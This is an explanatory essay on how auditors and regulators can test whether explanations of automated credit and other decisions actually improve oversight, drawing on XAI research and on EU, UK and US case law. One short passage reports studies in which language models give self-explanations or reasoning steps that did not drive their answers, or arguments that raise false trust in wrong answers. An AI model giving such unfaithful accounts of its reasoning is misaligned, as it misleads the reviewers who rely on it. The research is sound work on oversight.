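# How auditors and regulators can test whether an AI system's explanations matter to oversight

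## What explanations of AI decisions are, and when they matter

An explanation of an AI decision states why an automated system produced a particular output, such as a refused loan or a fraud alert. Banks, insurers, public agencies and makers of language models supply these explanations, partly because laws in many countries require them to. Researchers in explainable AI (XAI) develop methods for producing explanations, and researchers have also run experiments to measure what people do with them.

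An explanation can be plausible and have very little to do with the decision. Suppose a lender refuses a woman's loan application and writes that she hasn't lived at her address long enough. The reason is plausible because lenders do look at how settled an applicant is, but this lender would have refused her even if she had lived there twice as long.

An invented lender makes the case exact. It scores every applicant with one formula and approves those who reach 60:

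score = 2 × income in thousands of euros − 30 × missed payments − 0.5 × percentage of available credit in use + 3 × years at current address

The applicant earns €40,000, has one missed payment on her record, uses 60 per cent of her available credit and has lived at her address for five years. Her score is 80 − 30 − 30 + 15 = 35, and the lender refuses her. Without the missed payment, she would score 65 and get the loan. Ten years at her address would raise her score only to 50, and the lender would still refuse her. Time at the address does enter the formula, so the letter has some basis, but she would need more than thirteen years there to qualify if nothing else changed. Real lenders use many more inputs, and often models too complex to write on one line, but anyone can check a statement about this small formula by hand.

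### Kinds of explanation

The lender could explain the refusal in several forms.

- A feature attribution gives each input a share of the responsibility for the output: the missed payment and the credit use cost her 30 points each.
- A counterfactual explanation states what change in the inputs would have changed the outcome: with no missed payment, she would have had the loan.
- Reason codes are short standard phrases from a fixed list, such as "recent missed payment".
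- Decision rules set out the steps the system follows, in if-then form: if the score is below 60, refuse.
- A self-explanation is an account that a language model writes of its own answer, before or after giving it.

Decision rules can be the system itself, written so that people can read it. Feature attributions and counterfactuals usually come from a separate method, applied afterwards to a model too complex to read. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a Bank for International Settlements paper for financial supervisors, describes the two best-known attribution methods. SHAP divides a prediction among the input features. LIME makes many small changes to a case and fits a simpler model to the resulting predictions, which shows which features mattered most for cases like that one. The paper also lists problems with such methods: an explanation may not match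 the model's actual decision, it may change drastically after a small change in the data, and a misleading one can look plausible.

### Who reviews, and what they decide

A reviewer is anyone who checks an AI system without having built it. Reviewers include auditors, regulators, court experts and the case handler who reviews a refused applicant's complaint to a lender. The handler can reverse that one refusal. A regulator can order the lender to fix its process, and an auditor or supervisor may have to approve or stop a whole system.

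European authorities have recently acted against companies over automated credit decisions. According to HmbBfDI's *Zwischenbilanz 2025* (2025), an interim report, the Hamburg data protection authority fined a financial company €492,000 for not adequately answering customers who asked why it had rejected their credit card applications. The company had rejected them automatically, although the customers had good credit. The news site PPC Land reported in *Austrian authority rules credit scoring fully automated decisions unlawful* that the Austrian authority ruled in the same month against the credit agency KSV1870, whose automated score had led an energy supplier to reject a customer. The authority immediately restricted the agency's processing and ordered both the agency and the supplier to disclose more.

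These decisions call for different information. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues distinguish explanations of a single output, which concern customers most, from explanations of a model's overall behaviour, which concern developers, validators and regulators. An explanation of a single output is often most useful when it helps someone find a wrong entry. Such errors may be common. COMPAS, a risk score that US courts use in bail and parole decisions, needs more than 130 factors. If clerks mistype 1 per cent of them, more than half of completed surveys contain at least one error (Rudin 2018, *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*).

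An explanation matters when a reviewer could decide either way. If a case handler has no power to reverse a refusal, even a perfect explanation cannot improve what the handler does.

### Faithful explanations and useful ones

Faithfulness is how far the stated reasons match what drove the system's output. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, describe it as accuracy about the model's behaviour for a particular input. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) proposes testing whether people who have the explanation predict the model's output on related inputs better than people who lack it. The letter about the address does badly on this test, because someone who believed it would wrongly expect the lender to approve the same woman if she had lived in her home for ten years.

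Even this narrow property has no single measure. One common check is to remove the inputs that the explanation names and see whether the model's score drops. Another is to keep only those inputs and see whether the score stays about the same. Shanklin and colleagues prove that the two checks can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders, and they argue that the choice between them must depend on what the explanation is for.

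Whether an explanation is useful depends on the people using it. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) defines the behavioural value of an explanation as the difference between how well people decide with it and without it. That difference can be zero or negative, and there is little reason to assume it is positive. The paper cites a meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, covering 370 results on AI-assisted decisions, which found that adding an explanation did not significantly improve decision quality.

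Either property can hold without the other:

| | Decisions improve | Decisions do not improve |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful | A letter names the missed payment. The applicant sees that it is not hers, and the lender corrects the file. | People see the true coefficients of a price model and overlook its large mistakes. |
| Unfaithful | Randomly highlighted words lead people to follow a model that is much more accurate than they are. | A letter blames a short time at the address. The case handler confirms the date and upholds the refusal. |

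The price model comes from *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018), which reports four experiments with 3,800 participants. In the first, people estimated the selling prices of New York apartments with the help of a simple linear model. Everyone who had the model's help saw the same apartments and predictions, but only some saw the model's coefficients. Those people were better at guessing what the model would predict, at least when it used only two features. The last two apartments had more bathrooms than bedrooms, and the model priced them much too high. People who could see the coefficients corrected this error less than people who could not. In a later experiment, the gap nearly disappeared when participants saw a note that the apartment was unusual, which suggests that the coefficients, though accurate, had drawn attention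 away from the odd detail.

Shanklin and colleagues construct a credit example in which a defensible list of reasons omits the factor the applicant should check. A short credit history combined with high credit use adds 4 to a model's measure of default risk, but neither adds anything alone. Late payments add 3 and recent credit enquiries add 2.5. A standard attribution method splits the joint effect equally, 2 to each factor, so a notice with room for two reasons lists late payments and enquiries. If the credit-use figure is a reporting error, correcting it would remove the whole 4, more than correcting either listed reason would, but the notice gives the applicant no prompt to check it.

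The highlighted words come from Lai and Tan's *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (2018). Participants had to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. Without help they were right 51 per cent of the time, no better than chance, while the model was right 87 per cent of the time. Participants followed the model more often when they saw its verdict with randomly highlighted words than when they saw the verdict alone. Guo and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that random highlighting raised accuracy by 7 percentage points, against 10 for highlighting that reflected the model. Random highlighting helped because participants deferred to a model that was far more accurate than they were. With a worse model, the same deference would have lowered their accuracy.

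Fok and Weld (2023) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that an explanation's faithfulness is "largely irrelevant" to how well people decide with AI advice. They argue that explanations help decisions only insofar as they let a person verify the answer. For example, if a system states only that a maze has a way through, the user must trust it or solve the maze themselves. If it highlights a path, the user can quickly check it, whatever computation produced it. Guo and colleagues object that an explanation can help without revealing the answer, for instance by showing people that the model is unreliable, so that they rely more on their own knowledge.

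Fok and Weld limit their claim to people deciding individual cases. An auditor checking whether a lender's model relies on a forbidden characteristic needs to know what drove the outputs, and an unfaithful explanation could give an innocent reason instead. A reviewer deciding whether to repair or stop a system often needs a faithful explanation, though the price experiments suggest that faithfulness may not be enough.

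### Decision-relevant, decorative and misleading

An explanation is decision-relevant if a reviewer makes better decisions with it than without it. It is decorative if it leaves the quality of those decisions unchanged, however well it reads, and misleading if it makes them worse.

The letter about the short time at the address is decorative, because the handler checks the date of the move, finds it correct and upholds the refusal, as they would have done without the letter. MTR Legal's *Bank must pay fine due to GDPR violation* describes a real counterpart in Berlin. A customer with a high regular income and a good credit score asked why a bank's algorithm had rejected his application. The bank sent only general information about its scoring procedure, so he could not tell which data had counted against him.

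The same letter can deserve a different verdict when someone else uses it. Suppose that the missed payment belongs to another customer with a similar name, and that the handler would normally have read the whole credit file. If the letter leads the handler to check only the address, a wrong refusal that would otherwise have been overturned remains in place, and the letter is misleading. A verdict on an explanation therefore depends on who is reviewing and what they have to decide, and cannot be reached from the wording alone.

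Asking reviewers whether they found an explanation helpful also doesn't show whether it improved their decisions. In *Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025), 189 people practised choosing the best age to claim a US Social Security pension. After each practice case, one group received informative explanations, one received placebo explanations (texts that look like explanations but add no information), and one received none. When tested without help, the informative group made smaller errors than the placebo group and earned larger accuracy bonuses than either of the other groups. The placebo group did no better than the group that had received no explanations. Yet participants rated the two kinds of explanation as equally satisfying. The evidence that informative explanations are better than none is weaker, because the informative group's errors were not significantly smaller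 than those of the group without explanations.

An explanation can reduce one kind of mistake and increase another. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026), people judged a language model's answers to hard science problems. Half the answers were wrong. Showing people a text that argued for the answer raised acceptance of correct answers from 61 to 75 per cent. Judging by the paper's accuracy figures, it also raised acceptance of wrong answers from about 53 to 58 per cent. Overall accuracy went up, but a reviewer would be better off without the text if accepting a wrong answer is more than about three times as harmful as rejecting a right one. Showing arguments both for and against the answer worked better, cutting acceptance of wrong answers to about 47 per cent. These figures are rough because each group had only 25 people.

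Other papers use "decorative" to mean unfaithful. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) applies it to medical concepts that a model cites but does not rely on, and finds that only 19 per cent of the cited symptoms drove the answer. *Can Aha Moments be Fake?* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2025) applies it to steps in a model's written reasoning that have almost no effect on its final answer. Such a step may still help a reviewer. In one of the paper's examples, the model writes out a correct check of its own work but still gives a wrong answer. A reviewer who followed the check would catch the error.

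To judge whether an explanation matters to oversight, a reviewer first establishes what the law requires of it and which decision it should improve. The reviewer then changes the system's inputs to see whether the stated reasons hold. Trials that give the explanation to some people and not others show whether it helps them find errors and get wrong decisions reversed. Throughout, the reviewer has to keep the provider from choosing the evidence.

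## What European law requires an explanation to do

The main European duty to explain automated decisions comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied across the European Union since May 2018. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. A company may still take such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. When the company relies on the contract or on consent, it must let the person have a human intervene, state their point of view and contest the decision.

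Article 15(1)(h) lets anyone ask a company whether it takes such decisions about them. If it does, the company must give them "meaningful information about the logic involved" and describe the significance and likely consequences of the processing.

### The dispute over a right to explanation

Neither article contains the word "explanation". The word appears in recital 71, one of the non-binding introductory paragraphs that guide courts in reading the regulation. Goodman and Flaxman argued in 2016 that the GDPR would in effect create a right to explanation. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi replied in 2017 that it would not. They distinguished a general account of how a system works, which a company can write before any decision is made, from an account of why the system reached a particular decision. In their view, Article 15 guaranteed only the general account. Selbst and Powles replied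 that year that information is meaningful only if it helps people use their other rights, including the right to contest a decision.

Under the narrow reading, the invented lender could send every refused applicant the same sheet, listing income, missed payments, credit use and time at the address as the factors it considers. Under the wide reading, it would have to tell this applicant how those four factors led to her refusal. The Court of Justice of the European Union adopted the wide reading in 2025. In an earlier case, it had to decide which company makes the decision when one calculates a score and another acts on it.

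### When a score counts as a decision

A woman who had failed to get a loan asked SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency, how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA sent her a standard list of the types of data it uses but withheld the calculation as confidential. According to PPC Land's *German court says SCHUFA must explain why credit scores hurt consumers*, the data protection commissioner in the state of Hesse accepted this answer in June 2020, agreeing that the specific weights were a competitive advantage worth protecting. SCHUFA also argued that it made no decisions itself, because the lenders made them.

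That argument would have left her with nobody to ask for an explanation, because the lender had never seen the calculation and the agency, having decided nothing, would have owed her none. The Court closed this gap on 7 December 2023, in case C-634/21, by holding that producing a score automatically is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on the score when it chooses whether to make, carry out or end a contract. Such scoring is therefore lawful only under certain conditions, as PwC Deutschland's *EuGH* (2023) reported.

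The ruling did not settle how a refused customer could prove that a bank had drawn strongly on a score, and German courts soon disagreed. PayTechLaw's *The Determining Role of the Schufa Score in Third-Party Decisions* describes a March 2025 judgment in which a Bamberg court inferred the score's decisive role from its commercial use and from banks' letters. A month later, the regional court in Bayreuth presumed that a business that pays for scores relies on them unless shown otherwise (LG Bayreuth, *Scoring als automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall*, 2025). The higher court in Nuremberg put the whole burden of proof on the customer, reasoning that the agency could not be expected to help because it knew as little as the customer about how banks decide (OLG Nürnberg, 2025).

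Whether a bank draws strongly on a score is a causal question, which an auditor with access to the bank could answer by checking how often the bank's decision changes when the score does. The German courts had no such evidence and relied on letters and business relationships.

### "Actually applied"

The second ruling, C-203/22, arose after an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had broken the GDPR because it had neither given the customer meaningful information about the logic of the assessment nor sufficiently explained why it couldn't. The court responsible for enforcing that decision then asked the Court of Justice what the company had to do in practice.

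According to the CJEU's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the company must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied". The description must let the person understand which of their data the company used and how, and enable them to challenge the decision. The Court added that it could be appropriate to say to what extent different data would have changed the result. Handing over an algorithm would not be enough, because most people could not make sense of it.

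The word "actually" means that an explanation must be true as well as clear. A clear account of a procedure that the company does not follow fails this test, as does the hypothetical lender's letter about the short time at the address.

A better letter would use the Court's suggestion. The applicant scored 35 and needed 60, so she was 25 points short. The lender could tell her that it used four items and that any one of the following changes would have got her the loan:

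- no missed payment instead of one;
- credit use of 10 per cent instead of 60;
- an income of €52,500 instead of €40,000;
- a little over thirteen years at her address instead of five.

A reviewer can check each line by rerunning the formula, and the applicant can see which entries to check for mistakes. If the missed payment isn't hers, she has grounds for a challenge.

However, the Court said this kind of information might be appropriate but did not make it compulsory, and the press release does not specify which changes a company should report. The lender could truthfully report only the last line, and she would learn nothing about the missed payment. A reviewer who applies the Court's test therefore needs to check what the company left out as well as whether each statement is true.

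The Court's remark about algorithms is also consistent with the apartment-price experiments, in which seeing a model's coefficients did not help people catch its mistakes. But the Court was concerned with whether a layperson could understand the information, and did not consider evidence on whether having it helps people make better decisions.

### Trade secrets

The four lines also show why a company might resist disclosing them. They show that €12,500 of income is worth the same 25 points as 50 percentage points of credit use or eight and a third years at the address. A competitor could work out from this that the weights per thousand euros, per percentage point and per year are in the ratio 4 : 1 : 6. The line about the missed payment reveals less, because removing the missed payment adds more than 25 points. The company's worry therefore has some basis, although a handful of such statements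 would reveal far less about a model with hundreds of interacting inputs.

The Court ruled that a company that believes an answer would expose a trade secret, or other people's protected data, must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the applicant may see. National law may not make it a general rule to deny access whenever a trade secret is at stake.

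This procedure lets someone independent see the hidden part of the system, and they could compare it with the company's explanation. The press release describes a decision about disclosure but no requirement to make that comparison. An authority could make the decision properly without finding out whether the weights on paper are the ones the company uses.

### The German judgments of October 2026

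On 21 October 2026 the German Federal Court of Justice applied both rulings to SCHUFA in four cases, I ZR 227/25 to I ZR 230/25. *SCHUFA-Auskunft* (Schebitz, 2026) reports that SCHUFA had already sent the claimants their stored data and a table of the scores it had passed on in the previous twelve months, with a risk rating for each type of data. The claimants wanted to know how SCHUFA had produced the scores.

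One claimant received a letter with a table of figures for how likely he was to meet his obligations. The figures for enquiries by the same bank ranged from 2.13 to 22.43 per cent. Pfitzer (2026), in *Auskunft zum SCHUFA-Score*, notes that the letter did not explain the differences, so the man could not tell whether his data had changed between enquiries or SCHUFA had calculated the scores differently. A regional court dismissed his claim for an explanation, but the higher court in Dresden partly upheld it and ordered SCHUFA to disclose, among other things, how it weighted the data.

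SCHUFA appealed and won all four cases, but the court's reasoning went against it on secrecy, the issue it cared about most. Rijo (2026), in *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court*, reports that under the written judgments, SCHUFA must explain how it rated each type of data and how it weighed those ratings against each other if the score decided whether a business would deal with someone. It cannot refuse merely by calling the method a business secret. In 2014, under older German law, the same court had allowed SCHUFA to keep its weights secret.

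SCHUFA won because this duty depends on each score's effect. According to Hubrig's *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut* (2026), the Dresden court had ordered almost complete disclosure, but the federal judges held that the duty applies only if a score had real consequences for a contract. They also doubted whether it covers the "base score", which SCHUFA calculates only for consumers themselves and no lender sees. The Dresden court must now assess each score separately, and the claimants must rewrite two parts of their requests that the federal judges found too vague.

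The judgments also made the consequences easier to prove. Rijo reports that they named six higher regional courts that had asked too much of consumers. If SCHUFA sends a score and a refusal follows closely, courts are now to presume that the score caused it, a sequence Hubrig compares to lightning and thunder. The presumption spares customers from having to find out how the bank reached its decision, but closeness in time is weak evidence of cause. A bank might request a score on the same day even if it had already decided to refuse the customer for a different reason. The presumption can help a customer get an explanation, but a reviewer with access to the bank's records should still check whether the score made the difference.

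If the Dresden court finds that a score was decisive, SCHUFA will have to describe its ratings and weights. The reported reasoning does not provide for any test of that description, and the claimant will have no independent way of knowing whether it is right.

### Consumer credit law and the AI Act

Two newer European laws cover decisions in which a human takes part, which Article 22 of the GDPR largely leaves out. The first is the Consumer Credit Directive, 2023/2225, which applies from 20 November 2026. Whenever a creditworthiness assessment "involves" automated processing of personal data, Article 18(8) gives the consumer the right to ask the lender for a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the processing and its effect on the decision. The consumer may also give their own view and ask the lender to review both the assessment and the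 decision.

The applicant at the invented lender would have these rights even if an employee had looked at her score of 35 and signed the refusal. She wouldn't have to prove that the score was decisive. The duty to explain falls on the lender, which cannot send her to a credit agency instead. A lender that buys scores will therefore need to know enough about them to explain them.

A directive takes effect through national laws. Germany combined its implementing bill with a new rule on scoring, section 37a of the Federal Data Protection Act, which took effect on the same day. In its comments on the draft, the digital industry association Bitkom (2026) objected that the rule failed to provide legal certainty and criticised a blanket ban on using address data. Such a ban would be easier for a reviewer to enforce than a duty to explain, because the reviewer can change the address, run the system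 again and see whether the score changes.

The second law is the AI Act, the EU's general regulation of artificial intelligence. Its Annex III classes certain systems as high-risk, including those used for credit scoring. Article 86 applies when an organisation bases a decision on such a system's output, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person affected considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person has a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it.

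The three duties therefore cover different things. The GDPR requires an explanation of how the company used the person's data, the Consumer Credit Directive requires one of how the lender assessed their creditworthiness, and Article 86 requires one of the AI system's role in a decision that people may also have shaped. If a case handler at the lender refused the applicant because of a note in her file and never looked at the score, a list of the four inputs would describe the score accurately but mislead her about the decision. An explanation under Article 86 would have to say that the score played no role.

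The AI Act's recitals exclude systems that only carry out rules defined solely by people. If the lender's staff had chosen the four weights by hand, the formula would probably be outside the Act, but the GDPR and the credit directive would still apply to it.

It is unclear when Article 86 takes effect. The Act originally set 2 August 2026 for this article and most high-risk duties. The AI omnibus, a 2026 package of amendments, moved the Chapter III duties for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in another chapter, so it arguably already applies. But Chapter III also contains the rule that classifies systems as high-risk, so a lender could argue that the article has no high-risk systems to cover until December 2027. Until then, a reviewer can avoid that argument by relying on the credit directive.

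A separate European Commission proposal, published in November 2025, would amend Article 22 of the GDPR. It would let a company treat a fully automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. This would permit a wider range of automated decisions, making the explanations that accompany them more important. The current text applies until the Parliament and the Council adopt the change.

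*Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul, 2026) examines whether existing technical methods can meet these duties. The researchers scored ten common methods from 1 to 5 on properties such as faithfulness and stability, then combined the scores according to what each article of the AI Act requires. SHAP received 5 both for including relevant features and for leaving out irrelevant ones, while LIME received 2 for each and 1 for stability. The scores are expert judgements drawn from the literature. The researchers started with estimates by ChatGPT and revised them, and they warn that the scores do not prove compliance. The scores also rate methods in general, and a method with a good record can still produce a bad explanation of a particular refusal, as in the credit example by Shanklin and colleagues.

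### The United Kingdom

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR after leaving the EU and has since loosened its rule on automated decisions. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, which came into force in February 2026. In most cases, companies may now fully automate significant decisions as long as they provide safeguards. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data such as health records.

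Under Article 22C, the company must tell people about the decisions it has taken about them and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. People also keep the right to meaningful information about the logic behind those decisions. A decision counts as solely automated if no human had "meaningful" involvement in it, so the rules still apply to a lender whose case handler approves every score without reading the file. A reviewer can check for this by measuring how often handlers depart from the score and how long they spend on each case.

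British courts may take account of the Dun & Bradstreet ruling but don't have to follow it, so an applicant in London can't be sure that the "actually applied" standard protects her. Still, a description of a procedure the company didn't use would be hard to call meaningful information.

### What the authorities have penalised

The European Data Protection Board's notice *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* summarises the case with the largest penalty so far. The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers about events between 2018 and 2022. Uber's system had automatically suspended drivers' accounts over suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and had permanently closed some accounts when low ratings persisted. Drivers lost their income from Uber while their accounts were suspended or closed. The Dutch data protection authority found that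 Uber had broken the ban on fully automated decisions and had not told drivers enough about them. Uber has stopped the practice and appealed against the fine.

The authority found that Uber made decisions it should not have made and withheld information it should have given. The summary contains no mention of a check on whether the reasons drivers did receive were true. The authority could have checked this for the ratings by raising a suspended driver's rating in a copy of the system and seeing whether the account stayed open.

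The Hamburg authority's 2025 fine over rejected credit card applications relates more directly to the quality of explanations, because it concerned inadequate answers. Here too, the authority penalised what the answers left out. Its report does not describe comparing the company's answers with its system's behaviour.

Two Italian decisions of 7 October 2026 also arose from a refused loan, but the authority did not test whether the refusal had been explained or whether any explanation was true. An employee of the postal company Poste Italiane had applied through her employer for a loan from Deutsche Bank, which refused her. She complained that the bank had entered details of her finances in a shared platform where her colleagues could read them. The authority fined Poste €48,000 and the bank €33,000 because neither company's privacy notice named the other as a recipient of her data. Kerry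 Thornhill, who analyses the decisions in Contestability's *Before a refused applicant can contest the grounds, she has to know*, points out that the authority did not find that anyone had automated the refusal and did not assess the reasons for it.

The case still matters for oversight because, by the bank's own account, applicants learn only the final outcome, through Poste, and see nothing of the credit analysis. Contestability argues that an applicant in this position must first know which company made the decision and which holds the file, since a request to the wrong one fails. An auditor can check this early and cheaply by sending a request as a refused applicant would and recording who answers.

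Authorities understandably begin with missing answers. They can establish from the correspondence alone that a company didn't reply, whereas testing a reply takes access to the system and some technical skill. But a company that watches these cases will learn that it needs to send something, and may reasonably conclude that nobody will check it.

### Objections to the right

Edwards and Veale made one of the earliest objections in *Slave to the Algorithm?* (2017). They argued that most people lack the time and expertise to use an explanation, so a right to one could appear to give them control without changing the system. The small amounts at stake in the court cases support this argument, since few customers would go through several courts over a phone contract at €10 a month.

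*How Should AI Decisions Be Explained?* (Fresz, Dubovitskaya and colleagues, 2024) makes a more technical criticism. It derives requirements from several areas of European law and concludes that current methods do not fully meet them, mainly because one cannot rely on their explanations to be correct. This is a serious problem for feature attributions, because no simple experiment can establish what share of a refusal to attribute to each input. It is less serious for the kind of statement the Court suggested in 2025. One more run of the model, however complex, can show whether the applicant would have got the loan without the missed payment.

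Since the October judgments, people in Germany can look into SCHUFA's method only after a score has harmed them. Hubrig argues that this reduces a right of democratic control to a means of limiting damage. People can still prevent some harm by asking for their stored data at any time and correcting wrong entries, but they can no longer find out in advance which entries matter most. The GDPR does let data protection authorities demand information from a company without waiting for a refusal.

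The best reply to all three is that the Court gave the right a purpose, which is to enable the person to understand and challenge the decision. A text that no refused applicant could use therefore does not satisfy the law, however complete it is. This brings the legal standard close to that of a decision-relevant explanation. It also makes compliance partly an empirical question of whether applicants who receive the explanation are better at spotting and challenging wrong refusals than those who don't. No court or authority in these cases measured that, and the objection by Edwards and Veale will stand until someone does.

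Without waiting for the courts, reviewers can turn each of these duties into a question and answer it by examining the system, running it, or following what happens to a complaint.

| Duty | When it applies | What a reviewer can check |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | A solely automated decision has a legal or similarly significant effect | How often does the final decision differ from the one the score implies? |
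| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h), after Dun & Bradstreet | A person asks about such a decision | Does the answer name the data used, and does the system behave as the answer implies when those data change? |
| Federal Court of Justice, SCHUFA judgments | A score was decisive for a contract; courts presume this if a refusal closely followed it | Do the stated ratings and weights account for the score that SCHUFA sent? |
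| Trade-secret procedure | A company withholds information as secret | Did the authority or court receive the material, and does it match the system in use? |
| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | A credit assessment involves automated processing | Can the person who reviews the refusal reverse it, and do they ever do so? |
| AI Act, Article 86 | A high-risk system's output is a basis for a harmful decision | Does the decision change when the system's output changes, as the stated role implies? |
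| UK GDPR, Article 22C | A significant decision has no meaningful human involvement | Does a refused applicant who contests the decision reach someone who reads the file? |

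## What US credit law requires of reasons for refusal

In 1976, Congress amended the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), a 1974 law against discrimination in lending, to require US lenders to give reasons for refusing credit. The duty covers both human and automated decisions, so an applicant doesn't have to prove that a score was decisive. A lender must notify the applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. If it refuses, its adverse action notice must either give the specific reasons or explain how to ask for them. The same applies when a lender closes an account, worsens its terms or refuses to raise a credit limit.

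The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency that writes the detailed rules, traced the purposes of these notices in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022). Lawmakers expected lenders to discriminate less if they had to explain their decisions, and also wanted applicants to be able to improve their credit and correct wrong information that a lender had relied on. One notice may not serve all of these purposes. An applicant looking for a mistake needs to know which entries counted against her, while one who wants a loan next year needs to know how much would have to change.

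### The rules for stating reasons

Section 1002.9 of Regulation B sets out the detailed rules for notices. The reasons given must be specific and include the principal ones. A lender may not simply cite its internal policies or say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. The invented lender therefore could not tell its applicant only that she scored 35 and needed 60.

The CFPB's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, sets no fixed number of reasons but advises that more than four are unlikely to help the applicant. The reasons must accurately describe factors that the lender "actually considered or scored", and the lender may not leave out any factor that was a principal reason. The lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. For example, it can give "length of residence" as a reason without adding that the residence was too short.

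The letter that gave the applicant's short time at her address as the reason for refusal would not comply with these rules. The lender did score that factor, but the letter omits the missed payment and the credit use, which lowered her score far more.

The commentary also covers lenders that combine a score with human judgement. If the score alone led to the refusal, the reasons must come from the score. If the applicant passed the scoring stage and an employee then refused her, the reasons must come from what the employee reviewed, even if the score used some of the same factors. If her score fell in a grey band and an employee then refused her, the reasons must come from both stages. A lender that refuses automatically because of a single fact, such as a bankruptcy, must disclose that fact. An auditor can check much of this without examining the model, by comparing the notice with the lender's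 record of the stage at which it refused the application.

### How a lender selects the principal reasons

A lender needs a basis for comparison to say that a factor counted against an applicant. The commentary describes two acceptable comparisons. The lender can use the average points for each factor among applicants at or slightly above the pass mark, or among all applicants. The reasons for refusal are then the factors on which the refused applicant falls furthest below the average.

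Suppose that the invented lender's applicants who just passed average 61 points in total, and that all its applicants average 60. The two groups reach these totals in different ways:

| Factor | Her points | Average of those who just passed | Her shortfall | Average of all applicants | Her shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 80 | 72 | none | 76 | none |
| Missed payments | −30 | −9 | 21 | −21 | 9 |
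| Credit in use | −30 | −20 | 10 | −16 | 14 |
| Years at address | 15 | 18 | 3 | 21 | 6 |

The applicant's main problem is the missed payment if the lender compares her with people who just passed, but her credit use if it compares her with all applicants. One missed payment looks less unusual among all applicants because they include people with several missed payments whom the lender refused. The commentary permits either comparison, and her file and the formula are the same in both.

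With only four inputs, the lender would probably list the same three factors whichever average it used. A lender with fifty inputs and room for four reasons could send different notices depending on the average. The commentary allows lenders to calculate the averages while developing the system, so an applicant may be compared with people who applied years ago. It also accepts any other method whose results are "substantially similar" to those from either average, which is a loose standard when the two averages can produce different reasons. An auditor therefore needs the averages and their dates, as well as the formula, to recompute a notice.

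Modern attribution methods also require choosing a comparison group. For a formula that simply adds up points, SHAP gives each factor the applicant's points minus the group's average points for that factor. If the group were all applicants, she would get +4 for income, −9 for missed payments, −14 for credit use and −6 for time at the address, matching the differences in the table. In a model where factors interact, no factor has points of its own, and it is much less clear what would count as a "substantially similar" result.

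### Why a correct ranking may not help the applicant

The applicant is 25 points short, but neither ranking shows what would have earned her those points. Her missed payment puts her 21 points below the average for applicants who barely passed. Closing that gap would raise her score only to 56, and the lender would still refuse her. Without the missed payment, she would gain 30 points and get the loan, because a clean record scores higher than that group's average.

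The applicant might reasonably aim to reduce her credit use to 40 per cent, the average among people who just passed. That would bring her score to 45, but she would need to reduce her credit use to 10 per cent to pass, and the lender doesn't have to disclose that figure. The notice doesn't mention income because hers is above average, yet an extra €12,500 would also have reversed the refusal.

The ranking is also a poor guide to which mistakes matter. If she had two missed payments, she would score 5, and missed payments would again be the top reason compared with either average. If one of the two belonged to somebody else, the notice would have pointed her to a real error, but correcting it would raise her score only to 35, and she would still not get the loan.

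A lender could add counterfactual explanations, as the Court of Justice suggested in the Dun & Bradstreet case. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan argue in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2020) that both counterfactuals and principal reasons depend on assumptions about the applicant's life that a lender cannot check from its data. One assumption is that a change in an input matches something she can do. Another is that changes in different inputs are comparable, although the lender cannot tell from the data whether she would find it harder to earn €12,500 more or to pay off most of her cards. A change may also affect other parts of her life, and the model may change before she applies again.

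These assumptions fail easily even for the small formula. Suppose the applicant finds a better-paid job in another city. Moving resets her years at the address to zero and lowers her score by 15 points, so she now needs to earn €60,000 instead of €52,500. If the lender has meanwhile raised its pass mark to 66, removing the missed payment from her original file would no longer be enough.

Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan also point out that whoever selects the reasons gains power over the applicant, because she will act on the ones she is given. A lender could choose more helpful reasons if it knew more about her circumstances, but it would have to intrude on her privacy to learn about them.

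Their criticism is strongest when a notice is meant as advice on getting a later loan, and weaker when it is meant to help the applicant correct a mistake. To check her file, she needs to know which entries counted against her, however hard they would be to change.

### The case for short, standard notices

An applicant can read four short phrases in seconds and compare them with her credit report. If lenders use the same wording, a regulator can count the reasons across thousands of refusals and notice, for instance, that one branch gives "length of residence" unusually often. Short phrases also don't reveal the weights that companies in the European cases fought to keep secret.

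Standard wording gives lenders some legal certainty. Appendix C of Regulation B contains sample forms with checklists of common reasons for refusing credit. According to the appendix, as reproduced by CustomsMobile, a lender that uses the forms properly satisfies the notice requirement.

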